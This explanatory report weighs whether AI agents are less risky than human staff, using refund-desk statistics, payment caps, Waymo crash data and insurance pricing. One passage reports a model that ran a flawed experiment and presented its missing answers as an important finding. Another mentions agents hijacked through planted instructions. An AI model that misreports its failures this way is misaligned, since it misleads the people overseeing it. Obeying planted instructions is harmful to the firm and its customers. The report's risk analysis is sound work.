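One comparison of code favoured people. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software for its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It found an average of 10.8 problems in changes developers made with AI and 6.5 in those made without it. The models are now a year old, and the two groups weren't doing the same tasks. If developers used AI for larger changes, those changes would have had more problems for that reason alone.

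Customer service has less evidence of this kind. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares a specialised sales agent called Javo with a general-purpose agent and human sales staff. Javo resolved a customer's objection in 60% of conversations, at a cost of $0.06 per conversation, and people did so in 57%, at $3.40. Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15% of its audited messages, against 0.56% for the general-purpose agent. A firm that wants to replace its sales staff would also need to know how often those staff make such claims.

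### Epoch AI's test

In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

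The tasks come from Epoch's normal work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade each result against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in the October round, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those results if an employee had submitted it.

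One of the October failures would have been hard for a manager to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on text length, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Agents can do some of Epoch's work that the test leaves out. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. Epoch's standard is also what it expects of employees, who may not always meet it.

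Results on freelance work were similar earlier in the year. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the best agent had succeeded on 4.17% of projects by mid-2026 in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of whether a client would pay for an agent's work as they would for a freelancer's. But raters sometimes preferred AI's logos to human-made ones. Models have improved quickly since then, so the 4.17% figure is probably out of date. On the simulated workdays in *CoworkerBench*, the best model's success rate rose from about 20% in April to 68% in November.

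### Why equal error rates can mean unequal risk

Even if an agent and a person make mistakes in the same share of tasks, the agent makes them faster. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. If both get 1% of refunds wrong, an agent working at that speed makes 8.5 times as many errors before someone notices. Limiting refunds per hour would remove this difference but also give up some of the benefit of using an agent.

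An agent can also repeat one misunderstanding across every case. Suppose a new refund rule affects 12,000 refunds a year, divided equally among 20 staff, and each wrong refund costs $50. Each person has a 5% chance of misreading the rule and getting all 600 of their cases wrong. The agent has the same 5% chance of misreading it, but would then get all 12,000 wrong.

| Per year | 20 staff | One agent |
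|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of no loss | 36% | 95% |
| CVaR95 | about $101,000 | $600,000 |

The agent's expected loss is the same as the staff's, but its bad years are about six times as expensive. The calculation assumes that staff misread the rule independently and that nobody notices the mistakes for a year. If a faulty training manual misled everyone, the staff could lose $600,000 too. An advantage of the agent is that the firm can test it on the new rule beforehand and correct it once for every case.

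People's error rates can also vary with how often they are interrupted. *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2010) reports observations of nurses giving medicines in Australian hospitals. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. An agent doesn't get tired or lose its place when interrupted, though its results can vary between identical runs.

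The threat of dismissal or prison deters some staff from breaking rules, but it doesn't deter an agent. It also didn't deter the UBS trader, who went to prison, so a firm needs enforced limits for both staff and agents. An agent has no debts to pay off by stealing, but an attacker may be able to hijack it with a planted instruction.

The kinds of error that remain also matter. Between the three weakest and three strongest model configurations in *CoworkerBench*, failures to finish work fell 5.4-fold, while leaks of private information fell only 1.7-fold. A better agent may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them could be errors the firm can't undo.

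### What a fair comparison requires

A firm can learn most from a test on its own work. A refund desk could take a random set of past cases and have each one handled in three ways:

- A staff member decides alone.
- The agent decides alone.
- The agent and a staff member work together as they would in practice.

The staff and the agent should have the same records, refund policy and payment limits. The staff should work at their usual pace and with their usual checks. If a manager reviews every large refund by staff but nobody reviews the agent's, the results will reflect the manager's work as well as the difference between the staff and the agent.

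The firm should also use the same standard to find the agent's errors and the staff's, and graders shouldn't know who made each decision. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, and found that changing only the review standard raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. If a firm checks its refund agent's decisions line by line but counts staff errors only when customers complain, the agent will look worse even if it makes fewer mistakes.

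The graders' answers may also be wrong. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers compared their reading of privacy policies with an AI model's and traced four disagreements to their own mistakes. They missed one item in a policy divided into 26 collapsible menus. A firm should re-examine cases where the agent disagrees with the expected answer before counting them as the agent's errors.

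Each error, whether by staff or an agent, then needs a dollar cost measured the same way, because the group that makes fewer errors may still lose more money.

How a person and an agent divide the work can also change the result. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits in which AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those, so together they fix 64%. If AI flags only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate when staff review only flagged cases, but 25 reach it when staff also do ordinary reviews of the rest.

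## What evidence would show that an agent is less risky than a person?

A firm can find out within weeks whether an AI agent makes fewer ordinary errors on refunds than its staff do. Severe errors are so rare that comparing them would take decades, which is why the firm has to limit how much a severe error can cost and then test that the limit holds.

The most complete comparison of machines with people so far comes from driverless cars. After 271 million miles, the robotaxi company Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but it hasn't driven enough miles to report separately on deaths. An office firm has an advantage over Waymo because it can randomly assign cases to the agent or to staff.

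### What a claim has to state

The claim that an agent is "safer than our staff" is too vague to test. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. To compare losses, a firm also has to state how much work it checked for errors (the exposure) and how much the errors cost.

A complete claim for the refund desk might be: "On dollar refunds for orders less than a year old, with this model, prompt and set of tools, the agent paid the wrong person or amount in 0.5% of 4,700 cases, at an average cost of $50. Staff did so in 1% of 4,700 similar cases."

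Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the result is correct, and count it as a success when an agent stops because it lacks the information to continue. A firm that follows them should also report how often the agent stops, since an agent that passed every refund to staff would never fail by this definition.

Leaving out exposure can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that occurred in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is a moment when a self-driving car being tested leaves autonomous mode.

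| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the others.

The errors and the exposure also have to cover the same work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles come only from California. A firm would make the same mistake if it divided errors from three departments by the number of tasks in one.

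### How many tasks a comparison takes

Let p1 and p2 be the error rates of staff and agent. A standard formula gives the number of tasks that each group has to handle:

Tasks per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two rates were really equal, the firm would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. For error rates of 1% and 0.5%:

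- p1(1−p1) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- p2(1−p2) = 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975
- (p1 − p2)² = 0.005² = 0.000025
- Tasks per group = 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700

At about 329 refunds a day, the desk would have the 9,400 it needs in just over four weeks. Smaller differences take much longer to detect:

| Agent's error rate, if staff get 1% wrong | Refunds per group | Time for both groups |
|---|---|---|
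| 0.2% | 1,500 | 9 days |
| 0.5% | 4,700 | 4 weeks |
| 0.8% | 35,000 | 7 months |
| 0.9% | 148,000 | 2.5 years |

A firm that can't tell an error rate of 0.9% from one of 1% has little reason to worry, because at $50 an error the difference comes to only $6,000 a year for the desk.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads one rule may make dozens of related errors in a week. In the California data, Waymo's monthly figures varied about twice as much as independent events would. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. If an agent's errors clustered as much, the desk would need about 9,500 refunds per group instead of 4,700.

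### Why nobody can count disasters

Suppose the desk wants to show that its agent makes a severe error on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 refunds, the rate assumed for staff. The quickest possible proof is a long run with no severe errors at all. If p is the true rate:

- Chance of no severe error in n tasks = (1 − p)^n
- For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to make that chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05
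- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small

By the rule of three, the agent needs 3 million refunds without a severe error to show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000,000. That would take 25 years at 120,000 refunds a year. One severe error raises the requirement to about 4.7 million refunds, or nearly 40 years. Even an agent whose true rate was a tenth of the standard would have a 26% chance of failing the first test by making at least one severe error in 3 million refunds.

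The firm can't measure its staff's rate either. At 1 in 1,000,000, they make one severe error about every eight years.

One objection to the rule of three is that it uses only the track record. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving record adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

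Suppose a review of the agent's design leaves the firm 90% sure that the severe error rate is 1 in 10 million, with a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. After 300,000 refunds without a severe error, the firm can be 99.4% sure of the lower rate. But if the alternative were 1 in 1 million, the same record would raise its confidence only from 90% to 92%. Two and a half years of experience can therefore rule out a high error rate but not a moderate one, and the firm still has to justify its initial 90% confidence.

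### Testing the limit instead

A cap solves much of this problem, because the firm can trigger it on purpose as often as it likes. With a $200 cap, a $500,000 refund requires two failures. The agent has to attempt the payment, and the cap has to let it through. The firm can test each separately:

- If the agent handles 3,000 refunds without attempting an oversized payment, it probably attempts one on fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds.
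- If the cap blocks all of 3,000 deliberately oversized requests, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.
- If the two failures are unrelated, both occur together on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 refunds.

Six thousand tests can then provide the same evidence as 3 million refunds, though with each result at 95% confidence, the firm can be only about 90% confident in both. The calculation is weakest in assuming that the failures are unrelated. If the agent enters a refund in the wrong currency and the cap checks only the number, both fail at once. The test requests therefore have to include the kinds of mistakes the agent makes and cover every route by which money can leave.

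A cap also makes the average loss measurable. To estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, the firm needs:

Refunds = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × variance of the loss per refund ÷ (average loss per refund)²

For the agent in the refund-desk example, this gives:

| Cap on each severe error | Average loss per refund | Refunds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.25 | 8.7 million | 73 years |
| $20,000 | $0.45 | 1.9 million | 16 years |
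| $200 | $0.25 | 19,400 | 2 months |

A tight cap lets the firm check within months whether its estimate of the agent's cost was right. With a $200 cap, nearly all the loss comes from $50 errors that occur nearly every day, whereas without a cap, nearly all of it comes from errors that the firm will hardly ever see.

### What driverless cars have shown

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The rates for American drivers were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

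| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They also pointed out that the human benchmark changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

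By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
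|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison. It has driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's first row, but that figure applies only to cars with no fatal crashes.

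Waymo has tried to fill the gap by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An office firm can similarly test an agent on the situations that led to the firm's worst losses.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so independent studies matter. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

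The rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

Insurance claims provide a separate check, because they record when somebody demands money. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study involving Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*, Waymo had 9 property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and 2 injury claims where they would have had 26. That is 88% fewer property damage claims (range about 78% to 95%) and 92% fewer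 injury claims (range about 72% to 99%). Both injury claims were still open at the time, and the study counted claims without comparing their cost.

### How the benchmark changes the answer

Until 2025, US rules required driverless-car companies to report even trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of a car while turning into a car park. People report far less. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. Their figures show how much depends on that judgement:

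| Waymo incidents included | Incidents | Per million miles | Compared with people's 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would, or might, report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

If Teoh and colleagues had compared every Waymo incident with the crashes people report, Waymo would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

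The human crash rate depends just as much on how it is calculated. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate in both comparisons, by 90% with the first benchmark and about 75% with the second, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

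Critics raise several other objections:

- The average driver is a low bar. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point in its headline. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Part of the answer is that the claims study also compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.
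- Many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes by several driverless-car companies and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes an injury. But they can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag deployments, since its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.
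- The roads are limited. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The last objection proved important in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, which California regulators called an "imminent hazard". The earlier results didn't cover freeways, so the pause doesn't contradict them, but it shows that a good record provides little evidence about conditions it doesn't cover.

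### What carries over to office agents

Showing that an office agent is less risky than a person takes the same evidence as it does for a driverless car: a record of how much work the agent has done, one definition of failure for both agent and person, and a human benchmark from similar work. For a car, the work record is its driverless mileage. Among driverless car companies, only Waymo publishes this in enough detail for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash.

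Without mileage data, Jang could compare only the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Such comparisons can help engineers, but a company's cars could have a better mix and still crash more often.

In Jang's study, an AI model read the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. Data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model recognised only 7 of them. A firm that has a second model grade an agent from the agent's own account of its work could miss errors in the same way, so the grader should see the payment records.

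Other parts of the comparison don't carry over:

| | Driverless cars | Office agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | Police and insurance records covering billions of miles | Usually none, so the firm has to measure its own staff |
| Noticing a failure | Someone usually notices a crash | A wrong refund can stay hidden for months |
| Limiting the damage | No software can cap the cost of a collision | A payment cap can |
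| Choosing who does the work | Passengers decide where the cars go | The firm can assign each case at random |
| Applying the result elsewhere | Streets in different cities have much in common | Two firms' refund policies and tools may not |

Waymo's success shows that a careful comparison with human drivers can convince independent researchers, and how much driving that takes when nobody can cap the losses from a crash. It is not evidence that office agents are safe.

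### From past cases to live work

A firm can collect the evidence in four steps. The first two put no money at risk, because the agent can't make real payments.

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests on past cases | The rate of common errors, and whether they recur | How the agent handles situations missing from the records |
| Silent running | Whether the agent decides today's cases better than staff | What happens after the agent acts |
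| Randomised rollout | The difference in real losses, complaints and staff time | The rate of severe errors |
| Monitoring | Whether the earlier results still hold | The cause of a change |

In the first step, a random sample shows how the agent does on typical work but contains few unusual cases. If 1% of refunds are in a foreign currency, a sample of 4,700 includes only about 47 of them. Pan and colleagues recommend testing deliberately where failures are likely, for instance with faulty tools or planted instructions. To turn such results into an overall rate, the firm has to weight them:

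Overall error rate = sum of (share of the workload × error rate) over all types of case

If foreign-currency refunds make up 1% of all refunds, and the agent gets 5% of them and 0.4% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 0.45%. Without weighting each type of refund by its share of the total, a test set full of difficult cases would make the agent look much worse than it is.

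In silent running, the agent receives each new case at the same time as staff and records what it would do, but is not permitted to act. Because both decide every case, the desk gets its 4,700 comparisons in two weeks instead of four.

Grading also takes less work, because graders can tell who does better by examining only the refunds on which the agent and staff disagree. A case that both get wrong adds one error to each total, so it doesn't change the difference between them. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% and the staff's is 1%, and their errors are unrelated, the agent alone would be wrong on about 23 of the 4,700 refunds and staff alone on about 47, which leaves about 70 to examine. To learn how many errors each makes in total, graders also have to check a sample of the cases on which they agree.

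Silent running, in which the agent takes no actions, can't show how a customer would have answered the agent's question or whether the agent would have paid twice after a lost confirmation, because both depend on the agent acting.

In a randomised rollout, software assigns each new refund to the agent or to staff by chance, before anyone has looked at it. Otherwise, staff may keep the hard cases for themselves, which makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of refunds are hard, and the agent and the staff each get 0.2% of easy refunds and 4.2% of hard ones wrong. If the agent handles half of the easy refunds and staff handle everything else, the agent's error rate is 0.2% and the staff's is 1.5%, so the agent appears nearly eight times as reliable even though the two are equally good.

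For the same reason, the firm should count each case towards the side that first received it. If the agent passes a difficult refund to staff, any resulting error and the cost of the staff time should count against the agent's side. The firm should also send all of a customer's requests to the same side, so that the two groups don't affect each other.

The desk can give the agent less than half the work. If the agent handles 10% of refunds, the desk can detect the difference between 0.5% and 1% after about 1,900 agent refunds and 17,200 staff refunds, which takes 58 days. An even split would take half as long, but the agent would handle more than twice as many refunds.

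Each successful stage then justifies giving the agent a larger share of the work. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the same practice for driverless cars and calls it "confidence bootstrapping". It cites Bishop and colleagues, who consider the practice inevitable but warn that the confidence may be mistaken. A firm can allow for this by raising the agent's share before raising the cap.

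Monitoring also needs a random sample, because customers complain only about errors they notice and dislike. If the desk checks 100 of the agent's refunds a day, it needs about 16 days for an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. If the agent is handling all the refunds by then, the extra errors will have cost about $1,300. Slow detection is tolerable for errors of this size but not for severe ones, so the cap has to be in place from the first day.

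### When earlier evidence expires

Evidence applies only to the exact system that produced it. Pan and colleagues recommend that firms document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow, and retest whatever the change affects. Even an improvement can introduce new errors. For example, *AgentAbstain* found that some newer models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

Frequent updates make it even harder to prove that severe errors are rare. If the desk changes its model every three months, no version will be in use long enough to complete the 25-year test. Each version handles only 30,000 refunds. By the rule of three, 30,000 refunds without a severe error show only that such errors occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 refunds, which is 100 times too weak.

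One response is to pool the versions, as Waymo does. It combines all its driverless miles because dividing them by software release would leave too few for a comparison. It accepts that the total doesn't show whether a new release is safe, and judges each release separately before using it. But if the pooled record shows that past versions that passed the firm's checks also did well in live use, the firm has some reason to trust the checks when the next version passes.

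Not all the evidence expires at once:

| Change | What the firm has to repeat | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests on past cases, silent running and a small randomised rollout | Tests of the cap, and the staff's error rate |
| New wording in the prompt | Tests on past cases, especially those the wording concerns | Tests of the cap, and the staff's error rate |
| New tool, such as one that issues gift cards | Tests of the agent, and tests of the cap on the new route | Tests of the cap on the old routes |
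| New refund policy | Tests of both agent and staff, with new correct answers | Tests of the cap |

Because the cap sits outside the model, its test results are some of the most durable evidence a firm can have.

Pan and colleagues recommend keeping all this in a reliability case, a written argument that a firm prepares before it gives a system more freedom. They illustrate the headings with the California test data. For the refund desk, the entries might be:

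| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide and pay refunds under the current policy |
| Operating conditions | Dollar refunds for orders less than a year old, with a named version of the model, prompt and tools |
| Definition of failure | A wrong payee or amount, a wrongful refusal, a leak of customer data or any unauthorised action |
| Measures | Errors per 1,000 refunds, dollars lost per refund, and share of cases passed to staff |
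| Tests | 4,700 past cases, two weeks of silent running, and 3,000 oversized requests to the cap |
| Monitoring | A check of 100 random refunds a day |
| Limits and expiry | No evidence on foreign currencies; expires with any change to the model, prompt, tools or policy |

The last entry matters most in practice, because a firm may not notice a change. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and a colleague can add a tool without telling whoever ran the tests. The desk can have software compare the running version of each part with the version in the reliability case. If they differ, the software withdraws the agent's permission to pay and returns it to silent running until someone repeats the tests. If a provider doesn't disclose its updates, the desk can rerun a fixed set of past cases every night and check whether the answers change.

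## When is the remaining risk acceptable to a firm?

A firm can accept the remaining risk if the agent's work is worth more than the risk costs, including the cost of being ready for a bad year, and if the firm could survive the largest loss that the agent's limits allow. A good agent can plausibly meet both conditions on routine work under tight caps. Both are much harder to meet where one error could injure someone or expose customer data, because no payment limit caps the cost of such an error.

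Insurers can give a firm a useful outside opinion of the risk, because they lose money when they misjudge it. In 2026, some insurers moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while others sold cover for agents' errors, usually after technical tests.

### Charging for bad years

The basic test compares an agent's benefit with its expected loss and the cost of controls. Xu and colleagues add a charge for tail loss and the cost of administration. An agent is worth using if:

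Value of the work ≥ expected loss + λ × CVaR95 + cost of controls + administration

The tail charge reflects the money that a firm or its insurer has to keep available for a bad year. The factor λ is the price of each dollar of CVaR95. Xu and colleagues try values from 0 to 1, with 0.3 as their standard case. For the refund desk with a $20,000 cap on severe errors, λ = 0.3 gives:

| Per year | Agent | Staff |
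|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $54,000 | $62,400 |
| Tail charge | $32,400 | $25,200 |
| Total | $86,400 | $87,600 |

The agent's expected loss is $8,400 lower, but its bad years are worse, so its overall advantage is only $1,200. If λ is above 0.35, the agent's errors cost more than the staff's, and savings on labour have to cover the difference.

Without the cap, the totals are about $1.22 million for the agent and $309,000 for the staff. The agent would then have to save about $7.60 in labour per refund, compared with $4.25 when the firm ignores tail loss.

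A λ of 0.3 may be too low for an insurer. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums at that level covered claims and administration in 23.8% of periods. At λ = 1, they covered both in 79.8% of periods, but fewer customers bought the policy.

The rule also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any loss. A firm with $1 million in reserves shouldn't run the uncapped refund agent even if the rule supports it, because the agent's worst 5% of years cost nearly $2 million on average. The firm should first decide how much it can afford to lose, then set caps that keep the agent's losses below that amount, and only then consider whether the agent pays for itself.

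### From an agent's log to an estimated loss

Most firms have too few recorded losses to calculate these quantities from experience. Xu and colleagues estimate them from the log of an agent's actions, using fixed rules that an auditor can inspect:

- Software sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, moving money or deleting.
- It scores the call on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm.
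- It multiplies that score by a figure for irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file and 1 for a permanent deletion. A call that changes nothing therefore scores 0.
- It adds 60% of the average score to 40% of the average among the worst fifth of calls, so one dangerous call still counts among many harmless ones.
- It converts the result, R, into a probability of loss, 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
- It multiplies this probability by the likely cost, which depends on what the customer has at stake. For an insurance claim, it also applies the policy's deductible and limit.

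In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a bulk change on a live database. Eight of its ten calls change nothing. The repair scores 0.081 and the database change 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, of which about $5,500 is the tail charge. Few firms would pay that to automate one repair. The estimate is more useful as a warning before the database change, when someone can still require a dry run.

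However, the example doesn't quite follow the method. It uses only the worst of the ten calls, but the method averages the worst fifth, which is two calls. Averaging those two lowers the chance of loss to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. Because 13% is below the 15% threshold at which Xu and colleagues would halt the agent, the risky change would go ahead.

The score is also a weak predictor. Xu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 real coding runs, using task failure as a stand-in for loss. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

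### When a check is worth its cost

A firm should intervene before an action only if:

Expected loss without the check − expected loss with it ≥ cost of the check

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask also applies to any other check, including a sandbox or an automatic stop. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $35,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $350. An $80 review is worth doing if reviewers prevent 80% of such losses, because it saves an expected $280. If they prevent only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's study, the review saves about $48, which is less than it costs.

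Xu and colleagues applied this rule to the 1,000 real coding runs mentioned earlier. Reviewing 18.8% of the runs cut CVaR95 by 72%, from about $11,000 to $3,069. A simpler policy of reviewing every deletion, database change and financial action required checking 25.7% of runs and left CVaR95 at $5,018. These figures describe the riskiest 5% of runs, so they don't show how bad a firm's worst year would be.

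Only part of the test used real data:

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The agents' tool calls | Real coding runs |
| Customers | Four invented profiles, with average assets from $2,000 to $250,000 |
| Size of losses | Scenarios based on public incidents |
| Cost of a review | Estimates based on wages, from $20 to $220 |
| Share of the loss that a review prevents | An assumption for each type of customer |

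The last input matters most, because nobody reviewed the runs. If a review prevented only 13.6% of the loss, CVaR95 could not fall by more than 13.6%, whichever runs the firm chose to review. The 72% cut therefore shows what a firm could achieve with very effective checks. A control that reliably blocks an action would come closer to that cut than a tired reviewer would.

An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable. But the expert was checking suggested labels, which people tend to accept.

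Checks also made less difference to whether work was worth insuring in the real coding runs than in a simulated mix of work. With λ = 1, they raised the share of tasks worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5% in the simulation, but only from 83.6% to 83.9% in the coding runs. Most of the coding runs probably had too little at stake for a check to affect whether they were worth insuring.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

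Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent's risk only in a defined role, which means a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a record of comparable runs. One reason they give is that the number of past runs needed for pricing grows with the number of features that describe a run. If a refund agent takes at most 20 steps and five features describe each step, at most 100 features describe a run. If an agent may use any tool for any purpose, the number of features has no such limit.

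Xu and colleagues' proof gives a number of runs that is sufficient under its assumptions. It doesn't rule out pricing a general-purpose agent with other methods, and they accept that prediction may be possible in principle. Their contractual argument is more convincing. If the agent has no defined role, a customer can't tell which activities the premium covers, and an insurer can't verify that it has put the agent in the right risk class.

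A firm without insurance has the same problem. If an assistant answers emails one month and edits contracts the next, its record on emails is little help in estimating the cost of a bad contract. The firm can use one model for both jobs, but it should give each job its own tools, caps and tests. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set their own goals or explore freely, because there are no comparable runs to estimate their losses from.

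### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues concluded that agents were becoming harder to insure because of the worst cases, even though public incidents per use had apparently fallen. Lawsuits over deaths have followed the earlier case of an invented refund policy at Air Canada, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The claims in these lawsuits are still allegations.

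An insurer would care if worst-case losses rose, even if the average loss stayed the same. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 errors a year at $100 each, while another has a 1% chance each year of causing a single $10 million loss. Both have an expected annual loss of $100,000. The insurer can pay for the first agent's errors out of premiums, but it needs access to $10 million to cover the second.

Trout and colleagues also doubt that insurers can wait for better data, because agents improve so quickly that loss records soon cover versions firms no longer use. They want insurers to rely on repeated technical tests and to base premiums partly on how much a firm uses its agents.

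The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and gains if firms decide they need specialist cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry consider the warnings overstated and point to this interest. The other authors include staff of insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The decisions of insurers with no stake in AIUC are a better test.

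### What insurers exclude

Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers never priced this risk, and some now want to exclude it.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional exclusions written by ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers. They apply to general liability policies and let an insurer refuse claims arising from generative AI:

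| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
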